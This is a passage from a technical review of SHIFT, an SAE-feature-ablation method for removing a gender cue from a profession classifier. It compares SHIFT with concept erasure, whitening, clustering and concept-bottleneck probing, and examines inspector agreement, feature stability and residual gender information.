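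Refitting the LEACE classifier raised accuracy by 0.8 points but brought back about two thirds of the bias that erasure had removed. A likely explanation, based on a theorem by He and colleagues, is that LEACE equalised the means for men and women overall but left gender readable within professions, so the refitted classifier could use it. INLP's gap on biographies stayed low even after the final layer was retrained. This may be because the version used there trains each gender classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession, or because INLP removed far more directions than LEACE, but we can't tell which from these results. Either way, passing LEACE's test for gender doesn't guarantee that a retrained classifier will be unbiased.

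Two other studies compare SAEs with methods that use more information, but neither answers the question conclusively. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removes biases from the representations of CLIP, a model that links images and text. It compares several ways of choosing and removing SAE features with methods that project out directions, but not with LEACE or INLP. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used knowledge of the relevant concepts to build feature dictionaries for a grammatical task in GPT-2 Small. Newer SAEs were competitive with these supervised dictionaries at separating the concepts and controlling the model. This makes it plausible that SAE ablation could perform about as well as supervised erasure, but the task involved neither a spurious cue nor a retrained classifier.

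A small experiment could compare the methods directly. Researchers could fit LEACE and TC-LEACE on the averaged Pythia-70M activations of a few hundred gender-labelled biographies, retrain the probe on the ambiguous set, and plot its accuracy on the balanced set against the number of labels. The point where the curve crosses SHIFT's 93.1% would show how many labels are needed to match an SAE and an hour of inspection.

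The methods differ in what they need in order to fix the profession classifier and in what they guarantee:

| Method | Gender labels | Data beyond the ambiguous set | Trained SAE | Human inspection | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Yes | Gender must not coincide with profession | No | None | If run to completion, the linear classifiers it trains can't beat guessing on the fitting data |
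| R-LACE | Yes | Same as INLP | No | None | Exact for linear regression, approximate for classification |
| LEACE | Yes | Same as INLP | No | None | No linear predictor of gender has a lower convex loss than a constant on the fitting data |
| TC-LEACE | Yes | All four groups | No | None | The same as LEACE, but within each profession |
| Group balancing | Yes | All four groups | No | None | Every group has equal weight in training, but gender stays in the activations |
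| Worst-group optimisation | Yes | All four groups | No | None | Training targets the highest group loss, with no promise for new data |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes, to build the balanced set | A small balanced set | No | None | None |
| SHIFT | No | Unlabelled general text for the SAE | Yes | 46 to 67 features, about an hour at a minute each | None |

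## Which other methods need no labels for the cue?

Several other methods try to remove a cue without labels for it, but all of them face the problem that the labels in the ambiguous set fit gender as well as they fit profession. The set contains only biographies of female nurses and male professors, so a developer who wanted to classify gender could collect the same texts and split them the same way. A training method that receives only these texts and labels must produce the same classifier for both tasks. That classifier can't be good at both, since the tasks call for opposite answers on male nurses and female professors.

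Because of this identification problem, any method that succeeds on the ambiguous set must use information from outside it. In SHIFT, this information comes from the inspector, who would keep the pronoun features and ablate the nursing ones if gender were the target instead of profession. A method that would do the same thing for either target must be relying on an assumption about what cues are usually like.

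### Could more varied data supply the information?

Data from several environments can reveal a cue if its link to the label varies between them. Zhou and colleagues showed that, in their linear model, the variation is enough if the differences between environments together cover every spurious direction. If the activations have d dimensions and the target occupies k of them, this takes at least d − k + 1 environments. For Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions and a target with one direction, meeting the condition would take at least 512 environments. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer environments may be enough when the cue occupies only a few directions.

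Under some further assumptions, the data needed from each environment grows as 1/γ², where γ measures how much the cue varies. Even with enough data, finding the target may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues show that, if a related search problem is hard, in some cases every fast algorithm fails where an exhaustive search would succeed. In their synthetic tests, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method.

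The ambiguous set is a single environment, and splitting it into artificial ones doesn't help. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a simple example with two environments. The intended signal differs from the label 20% of the time in both, while the cue differs from it 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. Anyone who knows which environment each example came from can tell that the intended signal is the stable one. When the two environments are pooled in equal amounts, both signals differ from the label 20% of the time, so those rates no longer distinguish them.

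*ZIN* (2022) proves that methods that try to reconstruct environments can't identify all the intended features using side information computed from the training labels. Grouping examples by label leaves nothing to predict within each group, so every feature looks equally stable.

### Concept bottleneck probing

In concept bottleneck probing, the missing information is a list of words that describe the target. The version in the original SHIFT experiment adapts a method that Yan and colleagues developed in 2023 for medical images. It uses 20 keywords, ten for nurses (such as "hospital", "triage" and "medication") and ten for professors (such as "tenure", "dissertation" and "grant"). The procedure has four steps:

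1. Run each keyword through the language model and take the activation vector of its last token, from the layer the probe reads.
2. Subtract the average of the 20 vectors from each one. Without this step, they all point in nearly the same direction.
3. For each biography, compute the cosine similarity between its averaged activation x and each concept vector cᵢ, which is zᵢ = (x · cᵢ) / (|x| |cᵢ|).
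4. Train a linear probe on these 20 similarities, using the ambiguous set.

The probe never receives x itself. After step 2 the concept vectors add up to zero, so they span at most 19 of Pythia's 512 dimensions, and the probe can use only those. Concept erasure does roughly the opposite, removing the directions that carry gender and keeping the rest.

This method doesn't require an SAE, and the developer doesn't need to know that gender is the cue. The developer lists words to use, rather than words to ignore as in word deletion. If gender were the target, the developer would write a different list.

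The bottleneck can still pass on the cue if the concept vectors contain it. Suppose activations have two dimensions, profession and gender. A female nurse is at (0.6, 0.8), a male nurse at (0.6, −0.8), a female professor at (−0.6, 0.8) and a male professor at (−0.6, −0.8). If the vector for "hospital" is (1, 0), both nurses have a similarity of 0.6 and both professors −0.6. But if the model associates nursing with women, the vector for "nurse" might be (0.8, 0.6). The similarity is 0.96 for the female nurse, −0.96 for the male professor, and zero for the other two. Training is likely to give "nurse" more weight than "hospital" because it separates the two training classes more widely, although it can't distinguish a male nurse from a female professor.

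The first three columns of numbers are for concept bottleneck probing, and the last two show SHIFT's profession accuracy for comparison. Yin and colleagues ran the Gemma-2-9B test.

| Model | Profession | Gender | Worst group | SHIFT | SHIFT with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 88.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 | 76.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.7 | 50.0 | 91.5 | 77.1 | 96.0 |

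Concept bottleneck probing beats SHIFT on both Gemma models when SHIFT is used without retraining. The comparison is fairer with retraining, because concept bottleneck probing always trains a new probe. SHIFT then leads by 9.8 points on Pythia, 4.8 on Gemma-2-2B and only 1.3 on Gemma-2-9B. In the worst group on Gemma-2-9B, concept bottleneck probing leads by 91.5% to 90.3%. Three models without error bars aren't enough to establish a trend, but on Gemma-2-9B, the largest, concept bottleneck probing with a list of 20 words did almost as well as SHIFT with an SAE and a human inspector.

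On Pythia, the bottleneck probe still depends on gender. Its accuracies imply that it classified about 93% of the stereotypical biographies correctly and 73% of the others. Concept vectors that lean towards one gender, as in the example above, could explain this.

The researchers chose how to normalise the vectors by comparing performance, but they don't say whether they measured it on the balanced set. If they did, the scores could be slightly too high.

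The method also needs a target that keywords can describe. This is easy for professions such as nurse and professor, but it is much less clear which keywords would identify a correct answer, as a test on sycophancy would require.

### Does a sparse probe make inspection unnecessary?

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that can use only k of its inputs. Yin and colleagues test one on SAE features and report profession accuracies of 84.0% on Pythia-70M, 90.5% on Gemma-2-2B and 95.0% on Gemma-2-9B. If nobody inspected the probe's features, these results would leave little room for human judgment to improve accuracy. In the same table, SHIFT with retraining scores 9.1, 3.7 and 1.0 points higher on the three models, respectively.

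Sparsity alone is unlikely to remove the cue without labels for it. A sparse probe selects a few features that predict the training labels well, and a feature for "she" should be among the best predictors. The probe would select the same features if gender were the target.

The result is also hard to reconcile with CircuitLasso, which starts from a sparse classifier on SAE features too. If such classifiers already made little use of gender, the people inspecting CircuitLasso's classifier would have little to remove.

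Yin and colleagues describe the baseline ambiguously. They write that they trained the probe "with zero ablation to eliminate the irrelevant features". This could mean that they ablated nothing, or that they set irrelevant features to zero, in which case someone had to decide which ones were irrelevant. They also don't give the value of k.

All nine accuracies for this baseline, including those for gender and the worst group, end in .0 or .5. If they were reported to the nearest tenth of a point, this would happen by chance about once in two million times, so they are probably rounded more coarsely than the rest of the table. They are weak evidence about the value of human judgment. A better test would train the same sparse probe twice, with and without the features that an inspector rejects.

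### Whitening the activations

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method that needs no knowledge of the task. Whitening centres the activations, removes the correlations between their dimensions and rescales them so that every direction has the same variance. The developer then trains the probe as usual.

The argument starts from what logistic regression does when a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly. With long training or very weak regularisation, it approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights w that satisfy

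y (w · x) ≥ 1 for every training example

where the label y is 1 or −1. Keeping the weights small favours signals with a large variance, since a large signal needs only a small weight. For example, suppose the profession signal is always 1 or −1, the gender signal is always 5 or −5, and the two always agree. The smallest weights that work are 1/26 for profession and 5/26 for gender, so gender contributes 25/26 of the score.

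More generally, let λₖ be the variance in direction k, and let vₖ be the probe's weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of one. Ordinary max-margin training minimises

Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

which makes weight on high-variance directions cheap. On whitened data it minimises Σₖ vₖ² instead, and the discount disappears.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on three standard benchmarks. Waterbirds contains photos of land and water birds, with the background as the cue. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, with hair colour as the target and gender as the cue. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are the cue. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may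 not be a high-variance signal, and that the task may require attention to it.

Whitening adds the assumption that the cue has a larger variance than the target. A developer training a gender classifier on the ambiguous set would get the same whitened probe, so if whitening improves the probe for profession, it makes it worse for gender.

None of these experiments used a perfect cue. Even the smallest groups in the training data had 56 examples in Waterbirds, 1,387 in CelebA and 1,521 in MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues' main theorem also excludes perfect cues, but its formulas show what happens as a cue gets close to perfect. In their model, the target and the cue are each a value of 1 or −1 plus noise with variance σ², and the cue can have any scale. If the cue agrees with the label in a share κ of the examples, and ρ = 2κ − 1, the target's weight relative to the cue's, after correcting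 for scale, approaches

(1 + σ² − ρ²) / (ρ σ²)

With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this gives:

| Cue agrees with the label | Weight of target relative to cue |
|---|---|
| 90% | 46 |
| 99% | 5.1 |
| 99.9% | 1.4 |
| Approaching 100% | 1 |

Whitening almost eliminates the cue when one example in ten contradicts it, but has much less effect when only one in a thousand does. As that fraction approaches zero, the probe weights the target and the cue equally, so they cancel out for male nurses and female professors, and the probe performs at chance on them. That would still be better than the original Pythia probe, but far worse than SHIFT with retraining.

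The limit of 1 also depends on both signals being equally noisy. If they aren't, the same calculation gives more weight to the less noisy one. In biographies, the less noisy signal is probably gender, since nearly all of them contain pronouns.

### Finding examples that contradict the cue

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the few training examples in which the cue doesn't match the label. Nobody has to label the cue in these examples, because a strong cue makes them stand out.

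Suppose 90% of the nurses in a training set are women and 90% of the professors are men. Let each activation be a pair of numbers, the first for gender (2 for women and −2 for men) and the second for profession (1 for nurses and −1 for professors). The average nurse is then at (1.6, 1) and the average professor at (−1.6, −1). A male nurse, at (−2, 1), has a squared distance of 12.96 from the average nurse but only 4.16 from the average professor. He is identified as an exception because he is closer to the average for the other profession than to the average for his own.

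The method then has three further steps:

1. Average the ordinary members and the exceptions of each class separately, and take the midpoint. For nurses, the midpoint of (2, 1) and (−2, 1) is (0, 1), which contains no gender.
2. Learn a rescaling of each dimension that moves the examples towards their class's midpoint. In this example it shrinks the gender dimension to zero and leaves profession unchanged.
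3. Train a new classifier on the rescaled activations, drawing equally from the ordinary examples and the exceptions.

This works only if the cue is strong enough. If gender were 1 or −1 instead of 2 or −2, the male nurse would be slightly closer to the average nurse, and the method would miss him. In Li and colleagues' model, the profession signal has size 1, the gender signal has size B, and the cue is right with probability ρ. The exceptions stand out when (2ρ − 1)B² is greater than 1.

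Li and colleagues tested the method on the three benchmarks above and two others. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, with mentions of demographic groups as cues. CheXpert contains chest X-rays labelled as showing illness or not, with no cue named in advance. The table gives worst-group accuracy and includes Group DRO, which uses cue labels, for comparison.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Clustering method | Group DRO |
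|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 84.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 68.1 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.1 | 79.5 | 69.9 |
| CheXpert | 31.2 | 70.2 | 74.5 |

These are large gains for a method without cue labels, but average accuracy fell, for example from 89.8% to 81.9% on CheXpert. Li and colleagues also made gender the target and hair colour the cue in CelebA, and worst-group accuracy still rose from 90.6% to 92.4%. The method can help in both directions because the data contain examples that don't follow the usual pairing of hair colour and gender.

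The ambiguous set contains no such examples, and the method excludes any class in which it finds no exceptions. Li and colleagues didn't test a perfect cue, which would leave their method with no exceptions to use.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) addresses perfect cues by getting the missing examples from outside the training set. Its method trains several classifiers that all fit the training labels but disagree on unlabelled data from the population where the classifier will be used. It then uses a few labels from that population to choose which classifier to keep. The paper tests this on versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI in which the cue predicts every training label, and varies the number of extra labels from 4 to 128 on the first two. For the profession task, the developer would need unlabelled biographies that include some male nurses and female professors, and someone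 to label the professions of a few. Nobody would have to record gender, but those few profession labels are still disambiguating data, which SHIFT doesn't need.

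## Can people and language models tell which features are irrelevant?

SHIFT needs no cue labels because a person decides which features matter for the task. If that person rejects a nursing feature, the classifier loses useful information and gets worse on the ambiguous set, so the developer may notice. If they keep a pronoun feature, the classifier can still use gender. This improves accuracy on the ambiguous set, so the developer can't detect the mistake from their own data.

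Marks and colleagues rejected 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit. They checked these decisions by comparing them with a selection based on gender labels.

### The feature skyline

Marks and colleagues call this comparison the feature skyline. It uses gender labels instead of an inspector to select features. They used the balanced set to measure how much each feature in the circuit contributed to the classifier's gender accuracy, then ablated the top 55 features on Pythia and the top 43 on Gemma, the same numbers as in SHIFT. Neither row in the table includes retraining.

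| Method | Pythia-70M: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |

Marks and colleagues conclude that SHIFT "optimally or near-optimally identifies the best features to remove". This is generous for Gemma, where the skyline's profession accuracy is 4.8 points higher than SHIFT's. On Pythia, the two have equal profession accuracy. SHIFT has a large lead in worst-group accuracy on Pythia, but that lead is uncertain because the skyline's 62.9% doesn't fit its other two scores.

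The bigger problem is that both selections come from the same small circuit. Two lists that each contain 55 of the same 67 features must share at least 55 + 55 − 67 = 43 of them. On Gemma, each list contains 43 of the same 46 features, so the lists must share at least 43 + 43 − 46 = 40. If some of the 46 are active mainly on the start-of-text token, this minimum is higher, because Marks and colleagues excluded such features from both selections.

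An inspector who picked 55 features at random from the Pythia circuit would share about 45 (82%) with the skyline on average. For Gemma, the overlap would be about 40 of 43 (93%). SHIFT and the skyline could therefore get similar scores even if the inspector's judgment were no better than chance.

Good judgment could outperform the skyline, because the skyline ranks features by their effect on gender accuracy, regardless of how useful they are for recognising professions. It also ablates exactly as many features as the inspectors rejected, which may not be the best number.

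Besides ablating the whole circuit, researchers could run a stronger test by ablating random selections of its features. On Gemma there are only 15,180 ways to choose the three features to keep, so they could try a large sample and compare the results with SHIFT's 76.0%. The inspectors had more room for judgment on Pythia because they kept 12 features.

### Agreement beyond chance

It would also help to know whether a second inspector would have made the same choices. The share of features on which two people agree is a poor measure of this, because someone who rejected every feature without reading anything would agree with Marks and colleagues on 82% of the Pythia features and 93% of the Gemma features.

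Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

As *BAIT* (2026) explains, p_o is the proportion of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the proportion expected if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two inspectors each reject 55 of the 67 Pythia features, with these results:

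| | Second inspector rejects | Second inspector keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First inspector rejects | 50 | 5 |
| First inspector keeps | 5 | 7 |

The inspectors agree on 57 of the 67 features, so their observed agreement is p_o = 57/67 = 0.851. By chance, both would reject a feature with probability (55/67)² and both would keep it with probability (12/67)², so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.706. Kappa is then (0.851 − 0.706) / (1 − 0.706) = 0.49, which means their agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect.

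Kappa becomes erratic when nearly all the labels are the same. If two inspectors each kept three Gemma features and had two of those in common, kappa would be 0.64. With only one in common it would be 0.29, although they would still agree on 42 of 46 features. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason and reports raw agreement and two other coefficients. One of them, PABAK, assumes that chance agreement is 50%. But PABAK can hide disagreement about which features to keep. It would be 0.74 even if the three features each inspector kept were all different.

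Finishing the SHIFT procedure separately for each inspector and comparing the classifiers would be more informative. If several people who didn't know the cue listed different features but produced equally good classifiers, their disagreements wouldn't matter much.

### What human raters have judged

Other people rated how interpretable Marks and colleagues' features were, but not how relevant they were. A feature for "she" and a feature for "nurse" should both be rated as highly interpretable, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people would keep the right one.

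The raters also described each feature. They often named its topic, such as politics, and overlooked its grammatical role, such as plural nouns. In the profession task, this mistake could lead someone to label a feature "text about nurses" when it is active only on the feminine pronouns in such text. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators and with the task, and they expect more variation among a random sample of people than among their raters. They report no measure of agreement for their own relevance judgments.

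Experts can agree well when they sort features into fixed categories. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts chose the same category for 84.2% of the features, with a kappa of 0.79. But both had read GPT-4o's suggestions first, which probably raised their agreement.

### A language model as the inspector

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human inspector with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each feature, the prompt contained the five passages that activated it most out of 10,000 samples of web text, the five tokens it promoted most, and four worked examples. The model scored the feature's relation to each concept on this scale:

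- 4: most of the passages and promoted tokens clearly relate to the concept.
- 3: about half of them relate to it directly.
- 2: only some relate to it directly, and some more relate to it distantly.
- 1: none relate to it directly, but single tokens have a distant connection to its general domain.
- 0: none relate to it even distantly.

To improve the prompt, Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and looked at the cases where the model's ratings differed from theirs. After they revised the prompt, kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. They regard anything above 0.4 as reasonable.

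If the person and the model each labeled a third of the features as related to gender, they would agree on 56% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.44 would mean that they disagreed on 15 of the 60 features. Agreement on new features could be lower, because Karvonen and colleagues apparently measured it on the same examples they had used to revise the prompt. The lower kappa for gender doesn't necessarily mean that gender was harder to judge, since kappa also depends on how many features each rater labels as related.

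The model often gave a 0 to features that were related to a concept. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a feature as related if it scores 1 or higher. This helps protect profession features from ablation, but it can protect gender features too. A feature for "she" whose top passages mention a hospital might get a 1 for "nurse" and stay in the classifier.

The prompt also asked about gender by name, so this experiment, like the original one, tested only the recognition of a known cue.

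Karvonen and colleagues then ran SHIFT on many SAEs with and without the judge, scoring each SAE by how much of the possible improvement in the classifier's accuracy it achieved. The two sets of scores correlated at r = 0.81, so mostly the same SAEs did well either way. This is only weak evidence that the judge chose the right features, because the correlation would be exactly 1 even if using the judge halved every SAE's score.

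A larger comparison suggests that a language model can accept far too many features. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for SAE features that control personality traits in a model's writing. They steered the model with each of 723 candidates by adding different multiples of the feature's direction to the activations. Three psychologists and the language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking then judged whether the trait changed as expected. The psychologists discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

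| | Psychologists accept | Psychologists reject |
|---|---|---|
| Language model accepts | 103 | 183 |
| Language model rejects | 35 | 402 |

The model accepted 75% of the features that the psychologists accepted, but they rejected 64% of the features it accepted, even though it was prompted to reject a feature when unsure. Kappa between the model and the psychologists' consensus, calculated from these counts, is only 0.31. Before their discussion, the psychologists had an average kappa of 0.74 with one another, using a version of the measure for more than two raters. The results may not apply to SHIFT, where judges look at a display of what activates each feature instead of reading the steered model's writing.

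Language models do better when the question is narrower. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a language model and two people judged whether steering a feature had produced a particular effect in a text. The two people agreed on 93% of 191 texts, with a kappa of 0.85. The model found 98% of the effects the first person found, and about 10% of the effects it reported were false. To judge a feature's relevance, a person or model must also decide what the task requires.

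### Features that mix gender and profession

The inspector has to keep or reject each feature as a whole, but one feature can depend on both gender and profession. Marks and colleagues hedge even their clearest examples, writing that a feature for female-related words "probably" contributes to the use of gender and that a nursing feature "probably" relates to the profession.

Imagine two features with these average activations:

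| Group | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Male nurses | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Female professors | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Male professors | 0 | 0 |

A probe that used either feature alone, with a threshold of 0.45, would classify the whole ambiguous set correctly. It would also classify the average male nurse and female professor correctly if it used feature A, but would get both wrong if it used feature B. Both features are most active on female nurses, though, so a person who reads only the strongest examples can't tell the two features apart.

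The inspector could find out by writing a few sentences about male nurses and female professors and measuring the feature's activation on them. But the inspector would have to suspect gender first, and the new sentences would be a small amount of disambiguating data.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, automate a similar check. Given a proposed description of a feature, a language model writes passages that should activate it and closely related passages that shouldn't. If the feature is active on a share Act of the first group and inactive on a share Bnd of the second, the description scores

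2 × Act × Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

Suppose the description is "nursing", and the feature is active on nine of ten sentences about nurses but inactive on only three of ten sentences about women in other medical jobs. The score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.45, from which the inspector could tell that the description is too simple. Liu and colleagues built an agent that keeps revising its descriptions in response to such tests. On 100 Gemma-2-2B features it reached 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for the method from *SAGE* (2025), an earlier system that also tests and refines its explanations.

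### Convincing explanations can be wrong

Neuronpedia, the website that Marks and colleagues used, also offers automatic descriptions of features. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of descriptions that sound plausible but fail when tested. One mentions web development instructions, but texts written to match it don't activate the feature at all. The feature responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature is described as representing third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Marks and colleagues read the passages themselves, so they had a chance to catch such errors. A developer with thousands of features to inspect would probably have to rely on the descriptions.

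*FADE* (2025) compared Gemma SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features and found that the larger SAE's features didn't match their descriptions any better, perhaps because finer concepts are harder to put into words.

Some tests of explanations are also too easy. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a hypothetical feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. Predictions of its activity on random text would be almost perfectly accurate even if they were based on the description "Socrates feature", because the feature is nearly always inactive. In SHIFT, the equivalent mistake would be to keep a feature for nursing terms without noticing that it is also active on women's names.

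A fairer test uses equal numbers of passages where the feature is active and inactive. If the two topics were equally common, the Socrates description would then score 75%. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a balanced test of this kind on 200 random features from each SAE:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the passages that activate the feature most and writes a short description.
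2. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature.
3. It predicts which passages activate the feature, and its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score.

A fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. A description can reach that score while missing a fifth of the active passages, if it gets every inactive one right.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs had an average interpretability score of 0.88, so a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the language model itself uses. However, the constraint was fairly loose, since each direction could move by up to about 37 degrees. Scores were much lower when they fixed at random which inputs activate each feature and trained only the activation thresholds and the directions,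 with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of this test, some features were far more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most common. Pronouns are common in ordinary text, so gender may be one of the easier cues for an SAE to represent, and a rare cue might never appear on the inspector's list.

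Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. SHIFT can work with any direction that is active on "she" and carries gender information to the classifier, even if that direction doesn't match one of the model's own concepts. Other measures distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used human labels for the concepts in images, and some of its scores fell sharply when an untrained SAE replaced a trained one. That comparison is easier than the one with nearly random directions, because an untrained SAE has learned nothing.

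### What activates a feature and what it does

An inspector with an accurate description of what activates a feature may still not know what ablating it will do. Liu and colleagues describe a feature that is active on words for cats and makes the model more likely to write words such as "cute" and "lovely". In Gemma-2-2B, they found that inputs and outputs had different meanings for 70.7% of the features where they could interpret both reliably. Different meanings can still be related, as with cats and cuteness.

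Zhang and colleagues found a feature that was active on 88.4% of sentences describing conscientious behaviour and only 9.6% of sentences describing the opposite. Steering with it hardly changed the model's answers. Another feature did control conscientiousness, but it was most active on full stops. An inspector who looked only at the tokens where it was most active would probably mistake it for a punctuation feature and reject it. The inspector could just as easily reject a profession feature that behaved in the same way.

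SHIFT partly avoids this problem, because it chooses features for inspection by their estimated effect on the classifier. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) provides evidence for that choice. The researchers ablated single features in four combinations of models and SAEs and tested predictions of whether the probability of the correct answer would rise or fall. Gradient estimates got the direction right in 91% to 97% of the cases where there was an effect. A linear probe, which uses only how a feature's activation varies with the output, was right in 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than chance presumably in part because it reads only the last token and predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there.

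In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature with the strongest statistical association barely changes this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. So an inspector can use the gradient scores to see that a feature matters to the classifier, but still has to infer why, mostly from the passages that activate it.

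The words a feature promotes are also only indirect evidence of its effect on the classifier. Neuronpedia shows how a feature affects the language model's next-word predictions, but the profession classifier is a probe on averaged activations. A feature could promote "husband" and have little effect on the probe, or it could affect the probe through later layers without promoting any recognisable words.

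### Features that change between training runs

An inspector's judgments apply to only one SAE. If developers train another SAE on the same model and data with a different random seed, some of its features will be new, and someone will have to inspect those.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much ablating each one harmed the language model's predictions, and found that the highest-ranked features can be the least stable. For GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another training run of the SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Delisle and Tan attribute this to a few activation values so large that a single direction accounts for most of the variance. Each training run builds that direction from a different set of features, whose components in other directions cancel out. Ablating one of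 these features upsets the cancellation, so the feature looks important regardless of what it represents.

The effect depends on the SAE's design. Marks and colleagues' Pythia SAEs use an older design that penalises the size of the activations, which makes the model's largest direction less likely to split into many pieces. With that design, 95% to 100% of the top 50 features recurred in all eight models that Delisle and Tan compared. TopK SAEs were much less stable. On Pythia-160M, a slightly larger relative of the model in the SHIFT experiment, 9% of the top features recurred with TopK, compared with 96.5% with the older design. This instability may be a drawback of the single TopK SAE that gave Karvonen and colleagues their best result on Pythia-70M. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs of the type that Marks and colleagues used there shared 76% of their top features.

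These percentages describe features that matter for predicting the next word, so the features that matter to a profession classifier could be more or less stable. An inspector may also be able to spot some unstable features from their descriptions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), GPT-5 identified with 88% accuracy which of 100 features were unstable after reading only short explanations of them.

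The same paper finds that groups of features span similar sets of directions in different runs, even when the individual features don't match. If the inspector rejects every gender feature, it therefore matters little for SHIFT how the SAE has divided gender among them. Differences between runs are more of a concern when one run separates gender from nursing and another combines them in a single feature. Repeating SHIFT with SAEs from several training runs would show how often that happens and how much the final classifier's accuracy depends on it.

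## How much of the cue remains after ablation?

A classifier can stop using gender while its activations still contain it. Three separate tests are therefore needed to find out what an ablation has left behind:

- To check whether the classifier uses gender, researchers can compare its answers with people's gender on the balanced set.
- To check whether gender is still readable, they can train a new probe to predict it from the ablated activations.
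- To check whether gender could return, they can train the classifier further and see whether its answers follow gender again.

A developer who never changes the classifier may care only about the first test. Whether the cue can still be read from the activations matters if other people will use them, and whether the cue could return matters if anyone will retrain the classifier.

### What the published gender accuracy measures

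Marks and colleagues report that gender accuracy on Pythia-70M fell to 54.0% after ablation and to 52.0% after retraining. This accuracy tests how much the classifier uses gender. If Yin and colleagues were right to describe the same column as how predictable gender is from the classifier's representation, it would be a test of readability instead.

The oracle's results show that the first description is correct. The oracle uses unablated activations, and gender is easy to predict from those, since the original classifier matched it 87.4% of the time though it wasn't trained to predict gender. If the column measured how well gender can be predicted from the activations, the oracle would score at least 87.4%, but it scores 49.4%. The oracles in Yin and colleagues' Gemma experiments also score about 50%. Only the inconsistent rows for CircuitLasso without retraining remain doubtful.

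Marks and colleagues' claim that SHIFT almost completely removes the classifier's dependence on gender is well supported. But neither team reports training a new gender probe on the ablated activations, so the activations may still contain information about gender.

The features a probe reads can differ a lot from those the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) studies a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct will answer "True" or "False" when told to lie. The paper ranks SAE features in two lists, one by how closely they align with the probe and the other by how strongly they affect the model's answer. Only 22 of the top 200 features were on both lists. Ablating 16 features that were on both lists changed 13% of the answers, while ablating 16 that were only on the probe list changed 6%. A new gender probe could likewise read features that the profession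 classifier doesn't use.

### Gender in the SAE error

Ablation doesn't change the SAE error, so any gender information in the error remains. Marks and colleagues report that the error accounts for 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia's activations, and for 12% in the layer that the probe reads.

These percentages don't tell us how much gender the error contains, because a property can account for very little variance and still be easy to read. Suppose that along some direction, men's and women's activations are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ. A threshold halfway between the means then identifies gender with accuracy

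Φ(Δ / 2σ)

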